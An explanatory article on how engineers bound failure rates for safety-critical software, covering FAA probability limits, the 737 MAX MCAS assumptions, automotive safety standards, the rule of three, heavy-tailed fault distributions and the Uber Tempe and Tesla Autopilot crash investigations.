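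The FAA keeps the figures because aircraft designed with them and other safeguards have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not regard them as targets for the accident rate. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

### Why software gets no failure probability

Engineers collect failure rates for components and calculate how often several will fail together, since no manufacturer flies a system for a billion hours to check its failure rate. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and a second part fails once in a million hours. If the two are independent, the second part fails while the fault is present about once in a billion hours.

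The calculation fails if one cause, such as a loss of power or a design mistake, can disable both parts. Partly for this reason, the FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. It also does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion when experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

Software is harder to fit into such a calculation because it does not wear out. The FAA distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. A worn pump fails at a more or less random time, but a wrong line of code gives the same wrong result whenever the same inputs arrive in the same state, and it is present from the first day in every aircraft that runs the program. Adding a second identical computer does not help, because both will produce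 the same wrong result. The failure rate then depends on how often the triggering inputs occur in use, which the operational profile describes, but an engineer who had found the error would correct it rather than estimate its probability.

Engineers can look for errors in simple systems by testing everything. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex or integrated systems, because nobody can determine all their possible states or there are too many to test. For these systems it accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors before the aircraft enters service. Engineers write down the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, verify that the system meets them, and confirm that the design keeps faults contained. The more severe the possible effect of a failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. For software, manufacturers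 usually follow DO-178, an industry standard.

Development assurance gives regulators reasons for confidence, but it does not produce a failure rate. Its weakest point is the requirements. If the engineers have misunderstood what the aircraft or its pilots will do, a system that meets its specification exactly can still cause an accident.

### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot response

Boeing made such a mistake about pilots on the 737 MAX. It fitted this version of the 737 with larger engines, which tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor gave a high angle-of-attack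 reading. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later.

On 29 October 2018, the left-hand sensor of Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right-hand one. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few of these movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

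Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate when it should not. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing classed this as "major" in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force and follow the memorised emergency procedure. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

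To test the classification, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would have done, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in a real flight. Its test pilots therefore did not experience the reading's other effects: a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Boeing needed to know how pilots cope with all the effects of a false reading together, which is what the crews of the two aircraft faced.

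Boeing also had a warning about response times. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a US House of Representatives committee's finding that Boeing counted on a response within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds in an early simulator trial and found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing did not have to tell the FAA about this, but the committee, quoted by Business Jet Traveler, called its silence inexcusable. Indonesia's investigators put the assumed response time at three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

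During development, Boeing also raised MCAS's limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), this exceeded the movement in the original safety assessment. Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing reconsidered the hazard. The NTSB records that pilots evaluated the revised MCAS in a simulator and that Boeing kept the classification. The House committee found that Boeing had not rerun its safety assessments. The Indonesian investigators found that the simulator tests had covered neither the full 2.5 degrees nor repeated activations. All three accounts could be true if Boeing repeated only a limited simulator exercise.

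AirInsight quotes the Indonesian finding that the "major" classification exempted Boeing from two rigorous analyses required only for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. One starts with each possible failure and traces its effects, and the other starts with an accident and traces its possible causes. Either could have drawn attention to the fact that one faulty sensor was enough to set off MCAS. The FAA had already told designers in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the edition in force at the time, to assume that any single part would fail, however unlikely, and to make sure that the aircraft could still fly and land safely. Boeing would have had great difficulty defending a design that depended on one sensor if the classification had been "catastrophic".

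The Indonesian investigators blamed others as well as Boeing. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the country's transport safety committee, describes the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same faulty reading. That crew landed safely after the captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. Afterwards the captain did not report the stick shaker or his use of the switches, so the maintenance engineers lacked information they needed.

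Crews had handled false stall warnings before. KNKT found 27 reported stick-shaker events on Boeing 737s during or shortly after take-off between 2001 and 2018, or about three every two years. False warnings were therefore very rare per flight, but Boeing could expect more of them. On the MAX, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could also activate MCAS. This happened on three of the flights described here, and two of them crashed. Three flights are too few for a reliable crash rate, but they are hard to reconcile with the assumption that pilots would deal with the problem routinely.

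KNKT concluded that the assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. In its 2024 circular, the FAA asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, but it still regards numerical estimates of crew error as infeasible. A manufacturer may assume that the crew will act correctly if the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, so the numerical limit that applies can still depend on an assumption about people.

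### Exposure classes in cars

ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in cars' electrical and electronic systems, accounts for the driver in a similar way. Engineers pair a malfunction with a driving situation and rate severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure measures how often a car is in the situation. E1 covers situations with a very low probability, and as a guide, E2 means less than 1% of average operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E4 means more than 10%. Controllability is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer than 90% could.

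Suppose a fault in the power steering could turn the wheels sharply at motorway speed. The crash could kill, so the severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time on fast roads, so the exposure is E4. Few drivers could react in time, so the controllability is C3. These ratings give Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest of the four levels, A to D. The standard uses a table, but adding the three digits gives the same result: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

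A different fault might be just as deadly and hard to control, but dangerous only on snow and ice. If the engineers rate that situation E2, the total is 8 and the level falls to B. Neither fault's level depends on how often the fault occurs. Exposure is the *P(s)* of the earlier formula, and the ASIL determines how much work the manufacturer must do to keep *P(failure | s)* low. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures at the higher levels, but for software it prescribes development methods, much as the FAA does.

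An "E1 hazard" matters only in an uncommon situation, but the part responsible might fail every week. The class also depends on where people drive, since snow and ice take up far more driving time in Finland than in Spain. Car makers may relax the requirements when a situation is uncommon, even if they designed the car for it, whereas aircraft makers usually have to assume that a condition covered by the design will arise.

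Controllability raises the same problem as Boeing's assumption, because engineers have to predict how ordinary drivers will react to a fault most of them have never experienced. A driverless taxi has no driver ready to take over, so its manufacturer can't count on a driver's reaction to reduce the risk.

### Failures without a malfunction

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Its central term is the triggering condition, a specific feature of a scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction. Suppose an emergency braking system mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and brakes hard. Someone may be hurt if a lorry is close behind, even though the camera, the computer and the brakes all work. The shadow is the triggering condition. The definition does not require the condition to be rare, and a car may pass dozens of such shadows on a sunny day.

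The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

When test drivers discover the problem with the shadow, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. If the engineers then fix the software so that the car no longer brakes for shadows, the scenario moves to area 1. Engineers can reduce area 2 through analysis and targeted tests, since they know what to look for. For area 3, they rely on exploration, such as long drives on varied roads or randomised simulation, and must show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

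The four areas classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, not by how often they occur. Yellow raincoats were common in the earlier taxi example, but they belonged to area 3 until the taxi first made a mistake near one. A manufacturer that finds no new hazards in a million test miles has some evidence that no common hazards remain in area 3, and a longer test would provide stronger evidence.

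### What testing can establish

Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, and that its failure probability *p* is the same in each. The trials may be flight hours, taxi trips or queries to a language model, although researchers have developed other ways to estimate a model's rarest outputs. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

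$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the invented taxi company completes 100,000 test trips without a failure, it can claim with 95% confidence that its taxis fail in at most 3 of 100,000 trips. The true rate in that example was 1.9 per 100,000, so the claim would be correct. But the same test result would also be consistent with a failure rate ten times lower or 50% higher.

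A manufacturer would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 1,000 aircraft would take 342 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about life-critical software in 1993 and examined proposed ways around it. They argued that extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers remove errors takes almost as much testing as measuring the rate directly, because the last, rarest errors take so long to appear. Running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote doesn't avoid the testing either. The vote among three fairly unreliable programs would nearly always be right if they failed independently, but programmers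 may make the same mistakes, especially on the hardest inputs. Measuring how often the programs fail together takes about as long as testing the combined system. Development assurance does not solve this problem, because no one has an accepted method for converting good engineering practice into a failure rate.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. Showing that it was modestly safer than human drivers would take many times that distance, because the fleet would have some fatal crashes and analysts would have to distinguish between two similar rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that manufacturers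 could not prove the cars safe by test driving before selling them. A large commercial fleet can eventually cover the distance, but only by exposing passengers and other road users to the risk being studied.

All these calculations assume that the software and the conditions stay the same. A company that tests in a dry summer learns little about winter, and adding a new city changes the mix of situations its vehicles face. Software changes matter just as much. One new release, for example, changed how often Waymo's robotaxis passed stopped school buses. After each update, a company can count its earlier miles only if it has reason to believe the new version behaves at least as well as the old one. If a company updates its software every month and its fleet drives 10 million miles a month, it never has more than 10 million miles on one version. Even with no deaths in that time, it could use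 the rule of three to exclude only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 30 times the American average.

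## Whether failures come from a few common faults or many rare ones

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a system fails overall, but not on how many different ways it can fail. Two taxi services could each fail once in a million miles, one because of a handful of faults and the other because of thousands. Fixing a few faults would greatly reduce failures in the first service but barely reduce them in the second. Studies of ordinary software suggest that a few faults cause most failures, but Philip Koopman argues that driverless vehicles face an almost endless number of rare problems.

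### Faults in IBM software

In 1984 Edward Adams published a study of errors that customers reported in IBM software from 1975 to 1980. He had figures for how much customers used the software because IBM charged them by machine use. Most collections of fault reports lack such figures, as Jones (2020) pointed out in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a system safety mailing list. Jones calls Adams's data set tiny, but it is one of the few that are public.

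According to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation on one machine. Customers could find such faults within six years only because many machines ran the same software. If a fault causes a failure once in 5,000 years on one machine, it will cause about two failures a year across 10,000 machines.

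*Balancing static and dynamic testing* (Hatton, 2000) lists the eight classes of mean time to failure in Adams's data. The table shows how often one fault from each class would cause a failure if 1,000 machines ran for a year. For illustration only, the last column is calculated as if every class contained the same number of faults.

| Mean time to failure | Failures per year in 1,000 machines | Share of all failures |
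|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years | 625 | 68% |
| 5 years | 200 | 22% |
| 16 years | 63 | 7% |
| 50 years | 20 | 2% |
| 160 years | 6 | 0.7% |
| 500 years | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1,600 years | 0.6 | 0.07% |
| 5,000 years | 0.2 | 0.02% |

A fault that causes a failure every 1.6 years on average causes as many failures as 3,125 faults that each cause one every 5,000 years. A few common faults can therefore cause most of a program's failures, even if most of its faults are rare.

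Adams asked whether customers should install repairs for faults they had not yet encountered. Installing a repair takes work and may introduce new errors, so the repair may well be riskier than a fault that causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of use. He found that most of the benefit came from removing relatively few faults that often caused failures, which customers discovered early in the software's life. Once the code had seen hundreds of months of use, the typical customer did better to install repairs for most of the remaining faults only after they caused trouble.

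Ladkin draws a gloomier conclusion from the same study. He thinks even the best statistical testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, so it would reach only the top two classes in the table. He infers that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. But the remaining third in Adams's data is a share of the reported faults, which may be very different from their share of failures. Suppose 33 of a program's 100 faults each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, and another causes one every 1.6 years. The 33 together cause about one failure in 150 years, and the common fault causes about 95 times as many.

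Adams's data leave out every fault that no customer had encountered by 1980, so the code probably contained even more rare faults than appear in the reports.

An experiment described in *Software reliability* also found that the failure rates of individual errors varied widely. Researchers ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs and corrected the errors. Each correction reduced the overall failure rate by roughly the same proportion. If each correction halved the rate, the first would remove 50% of the original failures and the tenth about 0.1%.

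### Testing in proportion to use

If a few faults cause most failures, testers can find them by using the software as customers do. John Musa, a specialist in software reliability, developed the operational profile for this purpose. It lists a system's operations and how often each occurs. In Musa's (1999) example of a telephone service, 18% of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered voice calls without a pager, and 15% are fax calls. A tester with time for 1,000 tests would run 180, 170 and 150 on these three operations and divide the other 500 among the rest.

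Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997), in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, apply the formula for the taxi's overall failure rate to single inputs. In their simplified model, a program always gives the same result for the same input, so the probability of failure on any given input is either 0 or 1. The overall failure rate is then the share of use that falls on inputs where the program fails.

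Most testers prefer inputs they expect to cause failures. This can find more faults than testing with typical inputs, yet leave the program less reliable. Suppose one fault affects 1 in 1,000 of the inputs users supply, and 50 others each affect 1 in 10 million. A tester who concentrates on strange inputs might find all 50 rare faults but miss the common one. Fixing those 50 would prevent only about 0.5% of failures. A tester who runs 10,000 inputs in proportion to use will almost certainly trigger the common fault, but has only about a 5% chance of triggering any of the rare ones.

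Frankl and colleagues also construct cases in which searching for failures works better than testing in proportion to use. Searching works well if testers guess correctly where the program is weak. Testing in proportion to use depends on an accurate profile of that use, and even a rough profile takes considerable effort to produce. Earlier researchers had claimed that testing by operational profile gives the highest reliability practically achievable. *A Statistical Analysis of Operational Profile Driven Testing* (2016) notes that nobody had proved or refuted this claim, and finds that the benefit depends on several factors.

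Proportional testing also does little to check code that seldom runs, even when a failure there would be serious. Hatton describes a failure at the US telephone company AT&T on 15 January 1990, when a single misplaced line among 3 million lines of code bypassed the network's error recovery. For nine hours, millions of long-distance callers heard only that all circuits were busy. The reported loss was $1.1 billion. A tester who sampled ordinary calls would rarely have exercised the recovery code.

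How people use software may also explain why faults appear to cluster. Hatton cites an IBM operating system in which 4% of the modules contained 47% of the defects. A common claim is that 80% of reported faults occur in 20% of the code, and the blog post *Percentage of methods containing no reported faults* suggests that this 20% may account for 80% of execution. Programmers could then have spread their mistakes evenly, and customers would report the ones they encountered. On this view, how common a fault is depends partly on how customers use the software, and a change in use could make a rare fault common.

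### Koopman's heavy tail

A driverless taxi company can't choose its operational profile as easily as a telephone company, because other people decide what happens on the road. In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that the real world may produce a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises, in which many individually rare events add up to a substantial share of the total. If so, a company that drives until something fails, fixes it and drives on might never make its vehicles acceptably safe.

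Koopman (2018) illustrated the problem with two hypothetical fleets. Each has driven a billion test miles and encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

- One fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. It meets each kind about ten times during the test, so with luck its engineers fix everything.
- The other faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. It meets only about 1% of them during the test. Even if the engineers fix every one, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

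These numbers show what a heavy tail would do, but they are not evidence that one exists. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his slides. By 2026 he had become more confident that edge cases are endless, citing examples and the industry's experience. He writes that companies once hoped to capture every edge case by collecting enough data, but realised after spending tens of billions of dollars that there are too many.

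In the 2026 article, Koopman compares driving data to tickets for Powerball, an American lottery. A developer who studied the results of a million tickets could expect to see about one $50,000 prize but probably no prize of $1 million or more. Each ticket has a 1 in 292,201,338 chance of winning the grand prize, so a million tickets have about a 0.3% chance of including one that does. Koopman calls severe crashes "an inverse lottery winner" because they are so rare per mile that a large data set may contain none, even though they matter more than almost everything in it.

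The lottery comparison explains why a sample can miss the most important outcome, but it does not show that driving has a heavy tail of different causes, because a lottery has only one grand prize, with published odds. A single common fault that seldom kills anyone could produce the same long gaps between fatal crashes as thousands of rare faults, so the rarity of fatal crashes does not show that their causes are rare.

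A second invented fleet-sized calculation, with common hazards as well as rare ones, shows how the two patterns can coexist. Suppose taxis can meet 100,000 rare types of hazard, each once in a billion miles, and ten common types, each once in a million miles. Together the rare types arise once in 10,000 miles:

$$\frac{100{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The ten common types together arise once in 100,000 miles, so fixing all ten would remove only a tenth as much exposure to hazards as fixing all the rare types. But engineers would need to fix 10,000 rare types to get the same reduction as fixing those ten.

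If the company tests for 10 million miles, it should expect about 100 encounters with common hazards and 1,000 with rare ones. It will almost certainly see all ten common types and about 995 of the rare types. If it fixes all of these roughly 1,005 types, the average distance between encounters with unfixed hazards rises from about 9,100 miles to 10,100. The ten repairs for common types account for about 91% of the improvement, as Adams would have predicted. Almost all the remaining hazards are in Koopman's tail.

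But a vehicle can meet a hazard without failing. If the taxis mishandled 1 in 10 common hazards but only 1 in 1,000 rare ones, the common types would cause ten times as many failures as all the rare ones combined. Koopman's argument holds only if the vehicles meet many unfamiliar situations and handle them fairly badly.

The argument also assumes that the rare hazards differ enough that one repair does not fix thousands of them. A taxi that learns to avoid any large object in its lane does not need separate training for sofas, ladders and mattresses. Koopman expects engineers to make some progress by generalising from what they have seen to classes of unusual situations, but he doubts that this will be enough. He therefore also wants vehicles to detect unexpected situations and stay safe despite the uncertainty.

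### How the balance changes with use

A product can start with mostly common failures and later have mostly rare ones. Bishop and Bloomfield explain why with a simple model in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. They assume that usage of the software is stable, that engineers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that fixing one fault leaves the others unchanged.

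If a fault causes failures at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it goes undetected through *t* hours of use is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is therefore

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$$

If engineers remove faults as they cause failures, a fault's expected contribution to the failure rate after $t$ hours is largest when its own failure rate is $\lambda = 1/t$. After 1,000 hours, the faults that contribute most are those that cause a failure about once in 1,000 hours. Engineers have almost certainly removed the faults that cause a failure every hour, and a fault that causes one every million hours adds very little. After a million hours, that rare fault is among the most important ones left. The faults that matter most therefore become rarer as the product ages, even if nobody adds new ones.

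No fault can contribute more than $1/(et)$, where *e* is about 2.718, so a program that starts with *N* faults has an expected failure rate of at most

$$\lambda_t \leq \frac{N}{et}$$

A system with 100 faults would average at least 27 hours between failures after 1,000 hours of use, and at least 27,000 hours after a million. Bishop and Bloomfield compared this predicted minimum with data from an earlier experiment on three programs that had 31 distinct faults in total. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum.

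How quickly a product improves depends on how failure rates are distributed among its faults. If every tenfold range of rates contains the same number of faults, ten times as much use makes failures about ten times rarer. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the opposite extreme, a program with infinitely many faults that each have an infinitely small failure rate, and find that testing and correction leave the program's overall failure rate unchanged.

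Koopman's fleet, with 100,000 kinds of surprise, is close to that extreme for its first billion miles. Because the number of kinds is finite, the fleet would eventually improve, but only as its total distance approached 100 billion miles, which would take more than 800 years at 10 million miles a month. Long before then, new vehicles, road layouts and habits would have added other kinds of surprise.

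The process can also start again. Bishop and Bloomfield consider software that people use in different modes at different times, with separate faults in each mode. When users enter a new mode, the software has effectively no operating history there, and the failure rate may jump. A taxi company that moves from a dry city to a snowy one may therefore have many common failures after years of mostly rare ones.

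### Raw crash counts and rates

Crash reports usually describe the weather, the light and what the vehicle was doing, but counting them isn't enough to show which situations are most dangerous. In 1999, according to Hatton, General Motors had to recall 3.5 million vehicles because a software defect lengthened their stopping distances by 15 to 20 metres. Federal investigators received almost 11,000 complaints, and reports of 2,111 crashes and 293 injuries, or about one reported crash for every 1,700 vehicles recalled. To work out how often the defect caused a crash, an investigator would also need to know how often drivers braked in the conditions that triggered it, and how many of the crashes would have happened without it.

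For driverless taxis, the missing figure is usually the number of miles in each condition. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles, with these results:

| Conditions | Miles driven | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 80 million | 80 | 1 |
| Clear, night | 10 million | 40 | 4 |
| Rain, day | 2 million | 2 | 1 |
| Rain, night | 8 million | 32 | 4 |

The taxis crashed 3.4 times per million miles in rain and 1.3 times per million miles in clear weather, so rain appears to be more than twice as dangerous. Clear weather still accounted for 78% of the crashes because the taxis drove 90% of their miles in it.

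In this fleet, the measured crash rate is the same in rain as in clear weather, both by day and at night. Rain looks dangerous only because most of the rainy miles were driven at night, when the crash rate is higher. An analyst who adjusts for weather but not for light would send the engineers to work on the wrong problem. However, there were only two crashes in daytime rain, so the true rate there could easily be double the measured one.

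Miles are also a poor denominator for some manoeuvres. If 40% of crashes happen at junctions, a company needs to know how many junctions its taxis crossed, and preferably how many turns they made across oncoming traffic. A taxi that takes a motorway to the airport may drive 20 miles without making such a turn, while another makes ten in two miles.

Analysts who lack mileage figures sometimes compare the mix of automated taxis' crashes with that of human drivers, but they can't tell from this comparison alone why the two differ. If 15% of the taxis' crashes and 10% of human drivers' crashes happen in rain, the taxis may be unusually bad at driving in rain, or they may do more of their driving in it. They may also crash far less often than people in clear weather and only slightly less often in rain, which would raise rain's share of their crashes.

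A passenger deciding whether to travel on a wet night needs to know the crash rate in those conditions, while an engineer who wants to prevent as many crashes as possible also needs to know how many crashes happen in them.

### Counting repeated failures

To tell whether the crashes come from a few faults or many, engineers have to sort them by cause and count how often each cause recurs. Crash rates by weather and manoeuvre do not show this, even when they are accurate. All 80 crashes on clear days could come from one mistake in judging gaps in traffic, or from 80 unrelated causes.

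Koopman's two fleets would both record about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. In the fleet with 100 kinds, each kind would appear about ten times. In the fleet with 100,000 kinds, almost every surprise would appear only once. The statistician I. J. Good, who developed an idea of Alan Turing's, showed in 1953 how to turn such a record into a forecast:

$$P(\text{next failure is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of failures}}$$

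The result is close to 0 for the fleet with 100 kinds and about 99% for the one with 100,000. In the 10-million-mile test with both common and rare hazards, about 990 of the 1,100 encounters, or 90%, would be with types seen only once. For this calculation, engineers must keep recording encounters with a hazard after they have fixed it. Otherwise the repairs will keep repeats out of the record, and the tail will look heavier than it is.

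The answer still depends on what counts as one kind of failure. Frankl and colleagues warn that a "fault" has no unique definition, because programmers can usually correct the same failure in many ways. They prefer the term "failure region", which means the set of inputs on which a particular change stops the program from failing. In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, a fault's failure rate is the combined frequency of all the inputs that trigger it, so a fault can be common even though each input is rare.

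The early perception system that had trouble with yellow clothing may be an example. Koopman suggests that such a system might classify anything yellow as a road sign. Someone counting situations would list a child in a raincoat, a road worker in a vest and a cyclist in a yellow jacket as three edge cases, but an engineer who fixed all three with the same change would count one fault. Adams counted faults and Koopman mostly counts situations, so their findings conflict less than they appear to.

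Engineers can check this by replaying every recorded failure after each repair. If one change regularly fixes many failures that looked unrelated, there are fewer faults than the long list of situations suggests. If each change fixes only the failure that prompted it, Koopman's heavy tail is the better description. The replay is especially important for a learned driving system, because retraining can change its behaviour anywhere, including in situations it used to handle correctly.

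## Uber in Tempe and Tesla Autopilot: ordinary situations left outside the design

American investigations of an Uber test car and of Tesla's Autopilot reveal two problems with using an ODD to decide which crashes are the manufacturer's responsibility and which are misuse. The software can handle conditions inside its ODD badly, and a manufacturer can exclude conditions on paper while selling cars that operate in them.

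### A pedestrian between crosswalks

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber had fitted the car with an automated driving system it was still developing. The system was driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was responsible for supervising it.

The Tempe crash happened inside Uber's operational design domain. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber limited its tests in the area to mapped urban and rural routes, excluding highways, at speeds up to 45 mph. It allowed testing by day and night, but not in heavy rain or snow. The car was on a mapped route within the speed limit, and the road was dry and lit.

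The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
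| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects that were either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

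Unless a pedestrian was near a crosswalk, Uber's system did not assign them the goal of crossing the street. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, and it kept discarding the evidence that she was crossing. Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers, which is a little too simple, because the software could respond to people between crosswalks.

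The car had enough time to stop before hitting Herzberg. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so the system had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact. By then it had been detecting Herzberg for 3.5 seconds.

The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact and did not brake immediately. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, in which the system checked the hazard or the operator took over, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the pause began. If braking could no longer prevent the collision when the pause ended, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alarm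 came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The main safeguard in an emergency was therefore the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and back up about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

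The NTSB also blamed Uber for weakening this safeguard. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had a camera pointed at operators but rarely checked how they behaved. It had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, without fully replacing them.

People often cross city streets between crosswalks, and they had reasons to do so here. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other, and a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath. The city had put up four signs against crossing there, which suggests that some people did. When the city counted traffic for the NTSB a few months later, it found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours along about 500 feet of the road. A nearby concert probably raised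 the count, and some of those people may not have crossed the road. Even so, it is hard to call a pedestrian on that stretch a rare event.

The same stretch had no recorded pedestrian injury or death in ten years, although about 16,800 vehicles a day drove north along it. That record is better evidence that human drivers and pedestrians nearly always avoided each other than that pedestrians there were too rare to matter. In the earlier formula, it reflects a low conditional failure probability for human drivers, which Uber could not assume for its software.

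The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations, including the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it fits the NTSB's timeline, in which the sensors detected her early and the software misinterpreted what they detected.

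Mid-block crossings remain a concern. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) includes an open case from January 2026 in which a Waymo vehicle struck a nine-year-old crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California.

### Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic

Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes it as a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. Tesla designed it for limited-access highways, where vehicles join and leave by ramps and no traffic crosses the road, but did not prevent drivers from using it on other roads.

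On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that he had relied too heavily on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla's guidance and warnings advised against.

Nearly three years later, on 1 March 2019, a driver died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida. A lorry pulled across the path of his Model 3, which was travelling at 69 mph, and neither he nor Autopilot braked, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020). Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reports that traffic could join that five-mile stretch of road from about 34 intersections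 and private driveways. At 69 mph, the car would have passed one roughly every eight seconds. A driver on such a road expects that a lorry might pull out.

According to the NTSB's brief on the crash, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the road was outside Autopilot's ODD. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention. It listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot's use to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing factor.

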